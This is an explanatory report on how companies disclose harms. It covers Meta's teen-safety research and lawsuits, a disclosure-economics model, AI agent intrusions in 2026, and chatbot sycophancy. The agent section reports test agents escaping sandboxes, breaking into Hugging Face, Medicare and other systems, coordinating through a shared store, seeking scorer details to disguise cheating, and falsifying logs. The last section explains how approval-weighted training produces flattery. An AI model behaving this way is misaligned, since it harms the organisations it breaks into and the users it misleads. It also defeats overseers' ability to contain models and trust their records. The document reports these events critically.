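This route works badly when a company says nothing. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an omission violates the SEC's main anti-fraud rule only if it makes something the company did say misleading. A company that boasts about its safety research therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that never mentions it. The route is also limited because the SEC exists to protect investors, who may have profited from a feature that kept teenagers awake. The SEC is not known to have brought a case based on Haugen's complaints.

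### What other insiders and lawsuits revealed

Arturo Béjar, an engineering director who had worked on safety at Facebook until 2015, returned as a contractor in 2019. He worked on a survey that asked Instagram users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. About one in eight users under 16 reported an unwanted sexual advance. On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to the Senate, Béjar emailed his concerns to chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and other senior managers. After leaving the company, he testified to the Senate in November 2023.

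Béjar complained that Meta's public reports made such experiences look rare. Meta replied that the reports and the survey measured different things, and that surveys like his had led it to add features such as warnings about hurtful comments. The reports did measure something different, the share of views that were of content that broke Meta's rules. If bullying appeared in one view in 2,000, a teenager who looked at 300 posts a day would still see it about once a week. Both figures could be correct, but parents could learn much more from the survey about what their children were likely to encounter.

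In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told the Senate that the company had suppressed research on children in virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said his superiors ordered the researchers to delete the recording. According to documents that employees gave Congress, soon after Haugen's leak Meta's lawyers advised researchers to describe their findings more vaguely or to involve lawyers in sensitive studies, which could keep the results out of court.

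Meta called the allegations nonsense and said they were based on selected documents. It had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022. As for the recording, Meta pointed out that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That would justify deleting the child's personal details, but Meta could still have kept an anonymous record of what had happened.

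Legal discovery revealed another study, "Project Mercury", in which Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 to test what happened when people stopped using Facebook. School districts suing Meta quoted internal documents saying that people who stopped for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The plaintiffs allege that Meta then halted the work and blamed the result on negative press coverage, although one employee insisted the finding was valid. Fast Company reported that they also accuse Meta of lying to Congress about what it knew.

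A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, answered that Mercury was a pilot for a larger study. The researchers had hoped to overcome "expectation effects", in which people who believe Facebook is bad for them may feel better simply because they have given it up. Legal Reader quotes him as saying that the study stopped because this attempt failed.

Stone's objection is serious, because there is no placebo for deleting an app. But it also applies to Allcott's experiments, and those researchers published their results and discussed the limitations. An earlier experiment by Allcott and others, published in 2020, had found a small improvement in well-being when people left Facebook. Mercury would have added little to the science and matters more as evidence of whether Meta was candid with Congress.

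| Research | When Meta had it | When it came out | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey on body image and other problems | 2019 | September 2021 | Haugen's documents |
| Project Mercury | 2020 | November 2025 | Lawsuit by school districts |
| Survey of bad experiences | 2021 | November 2023 | Béjar |

These delays are short compared with DuPont's, partly because so many people at Meta could read the research.

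### The 2026 trials

In New Mexico's first trial against Meta, which was mainly about honesty, a jury found in March 2026 that the company had misrepresented the safety of Facebook and Instagram for young users, Reuters reported in *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. The jurors imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, a total of $375 million, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*. Like Haugen's complaints, the state's case could rely on the difference between what Meta knew and what it said, without proof that Instagram had caused any one child's depression.

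A second trial, before a judge, dealt with the harm itself. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, comparing them to a factory that pollutes the air, and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. He also ordered monthly limits on teenagers' use and tighter controls on contact with adults. But he repeatedly said that Section 230 and the First Amendment prevented him from changing Meta's algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay, according to Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026).

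Meta said it would appeal. It maintains that it has been open about how hard it is to find harmful content and that the state misrepresented the facts.

In Los Angeles, the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named Kaley, had to show that the apps had harmed her in particular. She said that using YouTube and Instagram from a young age had contributed to her depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. To get around Section 230, her lawyers attacked the design of the apps rather than the posts on them. The day after the New Mexico verdict, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta, and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges* reports that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours and were not unanimous.

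The jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in Kaley's harm, so its verdict doesn't settle the scientific question about teenagers in general. Meta responded that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Google, which owns YouTube, said it would also appeal.

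The trial of a federal lawsuit by 29 states began in Oakland on 18 August and ended in a settlement eight days later. Béjar testified there that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta admitted publicly, as NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports. The states also questioned Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, about "Take a Break", a feature Meta had promoted as a safety measure. An internal document showed that only 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation*.

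Meta did not admit wrongdoing. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* puts the expected payment at $12.2 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion if rival platforms accept similar terms. A separate deal with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

At a discount rate of 8%, Meta's ten equal payments totaling $12.2 billion are worth $8 billion to $9 billion today, a little over half of the $16 billion it earned in its latest quarter before the deal. But thousands of other cases remain, and the changes to the apps may cost Meta more than the payments. Unless a parent agrees otherwise, teenagers in the participating states will be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and will have no access between midnight and 6 a.m.

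A second Los Angeles trial began in October, but Meta settled with both plaintiffs around the start, leaving Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports that Meta said settlements were part of testing such cases and that it stood by its record. The same month, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case over statements about data privacy, misinformation and hate speech. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports that Meta plans to appeal that ruling as well.

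### When disclosure discourages research

After Haugen testified, Zuckerberg wrote to Facebook's employees that attacking companies for studying their effects would teach others that it was safer not to do such research. He had an obvious interest in that argument, but it has a respectable basis in economics. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) compares a rule that forces companies to publish what they know about their products' dangers with one that lets them choose.

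In their model, a company doesn't know how harmful its product is but can pay to find out. Consumers know how much harm such products do on average, but not how much a particular product does or whether the company has studied it. If disclosure is mandatory, the company must publish whatever it learns. If disclosure is voluntary, it publishes only good results.

Consumers become suspicious when a company is silent, but they don't assume the worst. Suppose half of all products are harmless, the other half do 100 units of harm, and half of the companies in each group study their products. The companies with good results publish them. Two-thirds of the silent companies never did a study, and their products do 50 units of harm on average. The remaining third are hiding a harm of 100. Consumers will therefore expect about 67 units of harm from any silent company, so a company that knows its product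 does 100 gains by saying nothing.

Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the knowledge companies have, because consumers see the bad results too. But a company that must publish bad results has less reason to look for them. Voluntary disclosure leads companies to run more studies, some of which produce good news that consumers would not otherwise have received. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, and they find no simple test for telling which.

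Liability for negligence leaves this result unchanged, because companies in the model take enough care to avoid paying. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Consumers then don't need to know the risk, since they will be fully compensated, and the two disclosure rules are equivalent. The company still has a reason to study the risk, because it needs to know its costs to set a price.

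Strict liability could not replace disclosure for Instagram unless courts could tell which teenagers' depression the app had caused. If courts compensated only some of the victims, families would still need to know the risk.

In a simplified example of the effect on research, a study costs a company 2 and is equally likely to produce a good or a bad result. Publishing a good result gains the company 10, and publishing a bad one loses it 10.

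| Rule | Good result | Bad result | Expected value after paying for the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can hide a bad result at no cost | +10 | 0 | +3 |
| The company must publish | +10 | −10 | −2 |
| The company can hide a bad result, but it has a 40% chance of coming out and costing 20 | +10 | −8 | −1 |

A company that can hide bad results orders the study, and one that must publish them doesn't.

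The example leaves out the losses a company suffers when its silence makes people suspicious. If a silent company loses 3 whether or not it has done a study, its expected result is −3 without the study and +1.5 with it. The study is then worth 4.5 instead of 3, because good results also clear the company of suspicion. This effect may be weak for Instagram, since teenagers don't pay for the app and many would keep using it even if Meta said nothing.

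The example also exaggerates how much mandatory disclosure discourages research. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company can adjust its price to the result, so information is always worth something and some companies will still pay for a cheap study. Neither version lets a company make its product safer after seeing the results. If Meta could fix a problem and reduce its loss from 10 to 4, the study would be worth +1 even with mandatory publication.

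### Did Meta study less?

No law required Meta to publish its internal research, so its history is not a clean test of the model. The last row of the table comes closest to Meta's position after 2021. Meta could keep a bad result private, but an employee might leak it or a court might order Meta to hand it over, and having concealed it would then make matters worse. With the table's numbers, a 30% chance of exposure is enough to cancel the study's value.

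The lawyers' advice to the virtual-reality researchers fits this prediction, if the whistleblowers described it accurately. The 180 approved studies are evidence against the prediction, but Meta gave no comparable figure for the years before Haugen's leak, and a count doesn't show whether researchers avoided the questions most likely to produce bad news. A company can also keep doing research while writing down less of what it finds.

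Meta halted Project Mercury in 2020, before Haugen's leak, so fear of another leak on that scale can't explain the decision. If the plaintiffs are right, Meta still paid for a study and kept quiet about the result, as the model predicts when disclosure is voluntary. But Meta also cooperated with Allcott's study of the 2020 election and let independent academics publish findings that were mildly bad for Instagram, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it hides every unfavourable result.

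So Meta's record gives the model only weak support. DuPont's decision in 1991 to postpone a health study until someone sued is a clearer example. If the effect is real, protecting whistleblowers has a drawback, because making leaks more likely can also lead companies to learn less.

### A duty to test

One remedy is to require companies to do the study as well as publish the result. In the example, the company would then lose 2 on average, but the public would get the result. The FDA gained a power of this kind over drugs in 2007. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if a government could perfectly control how much companies investigate, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one.

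A regulator could order tests of Instagram more easily than of most products, because Meta can switch a feature off for some users at random. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, Facebook tested hiding the number of likes and saw no change in users' overall well-being. The states' settlement nevertheless requires Meta to hide like counts from teenagers by default. The states may be right, since hiding likes could help vulnerable users without changing the average noticeably. Outsiders could judge this better if Meta had to publish such experiments in full.

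Under the settlement, Meta (2026) says it will regularly evaluate how often teenagers are exposed to harmful experiences and share consenting users' data with an independent research foundation. An auditor will check its compliance every year for five years. But these terms don't clearly oblige Meta to run experiments on whether its features cause harm, and the teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse.

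The auditor can see only "nonprivileged" records, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). If Meta runs a sensitive study through its lawyers, as the virtual-reality researchers described, the auditor may never see it. The public will get summaries, but the states apparently must keep the full audit reports confidential, as a researcher notes in Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's teen social media settlement*.

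The European Union's Digital Services Act already imposes a broader duty. It requires the largest platforms to assess, at least once a year, the risks they pose to minors and to people's mental well-being, and to give approved researchers access to data. But the platforms write the assessments themselves and can meet the duty without running any experiments.

A company with a duty to test could also choose a study too small to detect harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Allcott found for Instagram, a researcher would need about 10,000 people in each group. Few universities could recruit that many teenagers, but Meta has millions of them on its platforms. The regulator would therefore have to set the size of the study and the outcomes to measure before Meta began. Families would also have to consent.

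## The AI agent intrusions of 2026: how long each took to become known

When AI systems that companies were testing or training broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, most of the known victims did not find out for weeks or months. The developers held the clearest records of what had happened, but for much of that time had not looked at them. A break-in is still easier to establish than Instagram's effect on teenagers' mood, because it usually leaves a record. Measuring the effect on mood might take an experiment with 20,000 teenagers.

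An AI agent is a program built on a language model that works through a task in many steps. It might search the web, run code, and use the results to choose its next step. Developers usually train and test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer that is supposed to keep them away from outside systems. Some of these tests measure hacking ability. For those, the developer switches off safeguards that the public version has and tells the agent to break into a made-up target.

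Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into real systems. The OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face had found flaws in the software that kept them isolated. Anthropic's and Google's agents were in tests run with an outside firm, Irregular, where the sandbox was mistakenly connected to the internet. None of the developers had meant their agents to attack a real organisation.

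| Intrusion | When it happened | First to notice | Developer knew | Victim told | Public learned | What prompted publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Already knew, and learned the source by 21 July | 16 July (source on 21 July) | The victim's own disclosure |
| Anthropic agents at three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three) | 30 July | A review that followed OpenAI's announcement |
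| Google agents at three companies | May | Irregular | Late July | July | September | Questions from the *Wall Street Journal* |
| OpenAI agent at an Australian Medicare website | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | An announcement by the Australian government |

Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* mentions that Irregular was also involved in that case, but does not give the date of the incident or identify who found it.

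### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face runs a website where programmers share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion the company had detected earlier that week. An autonomous AI agent system had reached some of the company's internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was.

OpenAI didn't know either. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, where the agents had gone on to take over a research cluster. Investigators connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July. Citing a conference talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) adds in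 *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

The public therefore heard about the attack within five days of its start and learned whose agents were responsible within ten days. Hugging Face could reconstruct about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, but only OpenAI's records showed where the agents had come from.

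OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared software store. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour late that month. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store, and security staff rebuilt it, wiping the agents' messages. The people leading the repair did not know about the messages or what they meant. The hacking tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

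The Boeing engineer who approved the MCAS redesign said he had never heard of test results that his colleagues had. OpenAI seems to have had a similar problem, since one team had seen the behaviour but a different team decided how to respond to the crash.

California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company missed another warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents that were searching for security flaws, and OpenAI assumed this was part of a test of their abilities, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). If so, the mistake is understandable, because staff expect hacking during a hacking test and can easily dismiss an alert about it. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

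### Intrusions that the victims had missed

Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and had identified all three intrusions by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so evidence of it had existed for about three months before the review began.

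In the most serious case, Anthropic's agents took credentials from a company and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, an agent published a malicious software package in a public library. The package ran on 15 computers, and the library's automated security system removed it after about an hour, but the removal did not show that the package had come from a test at Anthropic. Anthropic tried to contact the three victims on 27 July but could reach only two, and neither had noticed anything.

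A victim might miss such an intrusion because nothing stops working when an agent reads some files and leaves. Public websites receive suspicious automated visits all the time, and an administrator who noticed this one would probably have seen only an unfamiliar address. The developer's records are far more informative because they contain each action the agent took and the reasoning it wrote down. An intrusion that took hours could therefore stay unknown for months, until the developer read those records.

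Google's agents broke into three companies in May, and Irregular told Google in late July, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. BOL News' *Google Gemini hacks three companies during security test* reports that Irregular says it also told the three companies in July. The public found out in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked Google about it. The press reports don't explain how the *Journal* learned of the case.

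Google had told federal authorities about the intrusions but decided not to tell the public. It reasoned that the intrusions had done no damage and that its model had stopped each time after reaching a real company's system, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, although a company that offers a bug bounty invites researchers to look for security flaws and report them.

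Google's silence was easier to defend than DuPont's, because the companies that needed to change their passwords knew what had happened. Other people could still have used the information, including developers running similar tests and legislators deciding whether to regulate them.

Hugging Face's discovery led to most of the others. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, Irregular told Google after the news broke, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while searching old records because of Hugging Face. OpenAI might have caught its agents anyway, since the alert on 19 July came from its own network. Without the publicity, though, Anthropic and Google would probably have taken longer to find out.

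The case that a victim noticed became public within days. Anthropic's earliest intrusion became public at least three months after it happened, but only six days after Anthropic found it. Google waited more than a month after learning of its case to publish anything, and might never have done so if a newspaper hadn't asked.

These cases do not show that victims are good at finding intrusions. Hugging Face is a technology company, and hundreds of agents were attacking it at once. The two organisations that Anthropic reached and the Australian agency had noticed nothing. There may also be intrusions that no victim, developer or journalist has found.

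OpenAI kept finding more incidents as it searched its old records. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, reports that it disclosed six more in September. Later that month, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had interacted with several American government sites in unexpected ways. OpenAI also revealed that agents had broken into RubyGems, a library of free software, in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI disclosed four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the newly disclosed incidents "critical", and had taken months to find and disclose them.

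### Why Australia waited 83 days

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the site denied it access to some data. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

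Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a detailed timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. It emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion in Australian time and 29 days after that record. The email went to an address for public reports of security flaws, and agency staff saw it almost 36 hours later.

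The government was responsible for some of the remaining delay. Its staff confirmed the flaw and took the website offline on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute did not hear about the intrusion until 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

Officials had also worried that OpenAI might publish first. The agency's chief information security officer wrote that he would ask OpenAI to say nothing publicly unless both sides agreed. He may just have wanted time to finish checking the damage. But a victim can have its own reasons to keep an intrusion quiet, so telling the victim does not ensure that the public finds out.

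Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Asked why nobody had contacted a minister, he replied that staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to deal with technical people, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. He also agreed that the intrusion might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

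OpenAI had some reason to check the facts first, because it was going through billions of test and training runs and false alarms would have wasted other organisations' time. But the flaw in the Medicare website stayed open while OpenAI waited. Services Australia shut the site within six days of the email, so it would probably have done so about four weeks earlier if the email had been sent on 12 August. Anyone else who found the flaw during those weeks could have used it.

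Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now informs the affected organisation even if it doesn't fully understand what happened. It also monitors training in real time, which he said allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome mandatory reporting.

By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records. The search goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

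### What the independent reviewers could check

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. It had also asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment for the work.

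OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had improvised. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. To test whether the records were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated from this sample that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

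The review also changed the explanation for the attack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) had announced that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly looking for information about the automated scorer, so they could pass off their cheating as legitimate. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in August. Its first announcement was useful even though it was partly wrong about the motive, which supports Kwon's later view that it is better to inform people early with partial information.

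The records were not fully reliable, because agents had falsified the log in about 7% of the transcripts. The reviewers found only small trials of this, but they could not rule out more skilful tampering.

They also had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors in its analysis. They did not catch it lying, but they admit they might have missed a lie.

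The terms of the review left bigger gaps. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. This left out the first signs in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster. The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security damage extended, how well the company had investigated, and whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. The reviewers could not run the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

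The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but not of why OpenAI took until 20 July to find out. The best source on that is still OpenAI, which said in August that it was continuing to review how its staff had handled the early signs.

METR has since called for outside investigators to have broader access, including the ability to run the models and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results.

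Inc. Russia reports that in November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives METR and three other groups access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property.

### California's lawsuit and other official inquiries

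California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, formally demanded information from OpenAI on 30 September. According to his complaint, the company replied with a 14-page letter about incidents that were already public and provided none of the documents he had asked for. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. No court has yet tested his allegations.

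According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The incidents were not necessarily all successful break-ins, and some of the undisclosed ones may have been trivial. But Bonta alleges that in some cases agents reached the personal data of other organisations' employees. He says OpenAI notified dozens of organisations of intrusions, most of which the public had not heard about.

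The complaint also says that on 20 September an agent escaped from its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, whereas it had taken weeks to find the Medicare intrusion. But nothing stopped the training run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety. It points out that it investigated the Hugging Face attack in detail and published the results, and it objects that the lawsuit singles out one company for a risk that all large developers face. The cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta support that objection, but they don't resolve the complaint that OpenAI left many of its own incidents undisclosed.

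Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI was spending each day to search its records. If it counted each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, the total would be $88 million. Bonta also wants an injunction and an order to end the alleged nuisance, which could affect how OpenAI tests its agents more than a $400,000 penalty would.

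The Australian government is still considering whether the Medicare intrusion broke the law. In the United States, Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have signalled that they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

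## Chatbots and users' mental health: harm that builds up over months

OpenAI could search its records for the moment an agent broke into the Medicare website. When someone loses touch with reality over three months of conversations with ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, there may be no such moment to find, because each reply can look harmless or even kind.

A user's account usually keeps their conversations, so the user's family can often read them afterwards, whereas nobody in Parkersburg could read DuPont's files. But only the company can compare one user's conversations with those of millions of others.

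### How training can make a model flatter people

Developers train chatbots partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

Giving too much weight to users' approval can make a model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for a model that pursues human approval single-mindedly, often through flattery or agreement. Suppose a man asks whether he has invented a formula that could break the internet. A sycophantic model might congratulate him instead of pointing out his mistake.

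| Answer | Accuracy | Approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the mistake | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Congratulates him | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the honest answer at 20% and the flattering one at 50%. With these scores, the switch happens at about 44%, and it can happen without anyone at the company intending it.

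A thumbs-up records only what a user thought of one answer, not whether he has since stopped sleeping. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Sycophancy can compound in a long conversation, as the user states a belief, the model agrees, and the user then states the belief more confidently.

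Some experimental evidence supports the first steps of this process. In a 2025 preprint, the computer scientist Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with about 1,600 people, some of whom used a chatbot to discuss a real quarrel. Those who got flattering answers became surer that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the flattering answers as better, so a developer that trains on ratings will tend to reward flattery. But these effects appeared after one conversation and are much milder than psychosis that develops over months.

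### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had tried a ChatGPT update on a small group of users, who liked its answers and were more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model felt off because it was too eager to praise people and keep them talking, but managers went with the users' preferences. OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release, although its competitor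 Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained of absurd flattery, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. The rollback began on Monday and took about a day.

People noticed the flattery this quickly because anyone could see it in a single answer and post it online. Its effect on vulnerable people was much harder to see. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was also sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman had said when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. But the March version was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. It did not release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

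OpenAI had warnings in March, when Altman and other executives received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of distress. As with its agents' logs, the company had the evidence in its records but had not examined it.

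Some OpenAI employees had worried about harm to users for years. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at the company, tested how its language model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the *Times* that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Although employees could foresee the general risk, OpenAI could have learned that a particular version was hurting people only by measuring the harm.

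### What OpenAI's estimates measure

OpenAI published its first estimates on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. Its staff described each kind of worrying conversation in detail, asked clinicians to review the descriptions, and estimated how often real conversations matched them. The last column applies the percentages to about 800 million weekly users, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* does.

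| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so they should not be added together. OpenAI also warns that its detection produces false alarms, which are a serious problem when a condition is rare. Suppose 300 of every million users really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them finds 240. If it also wrongly flags one in 2,200 of everyone else, it adds about 450 false alarms. It then flags roughly 700 people, or 0.07%, about two-thirds of them wrongly. But the detector also misses anyone who never types anything revealing.

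A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people have these conversations over a year. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people appear every week, to about 29 million, if different people appear each week. A total near the low end would suggest long-lasting trouble, while one near the high end would suggest brief episodes or a lot of false alarms.

For slow-emerging harm, the biggest limitation is that this is a single snapshot. OpenAI warned that later measurements might not be comparable because its methods would change. More recently, OpenAI said that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. That figure is even less useful because it doesn't measure how many people are in distress.

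### What a comparison group would show

Even a perfect count of distressed users would not show how much of their distress ChatGPT causes. In U.S. federal surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year. Some of them would tell a chatbot about it even if the chatbot did no harm, and some may feel better for doing so. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how often similar people develop the same problems without it, or with a less agreeable version of it.

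In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began studying how ChatGPT affects users' mental health. They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, while using the voice feature made no difference. The researchers assigned voice or text at random, but participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may have chatted more. No group went without ChatGPT for comparison.

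The study was also far too small to support any conclusions about psychosis. Researchers who pooled studies from many countries found about 27 new cases of psychotic illness per 100,000 people a year. Here is what we would expect to see in a trial if ChatGPT doubled that rate.

| People in each group | Length of study | New cases without ChatGPT | New cases with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | One month | 0.01 | 0.02 |
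| 10,000 | One year | 3 | 5 |
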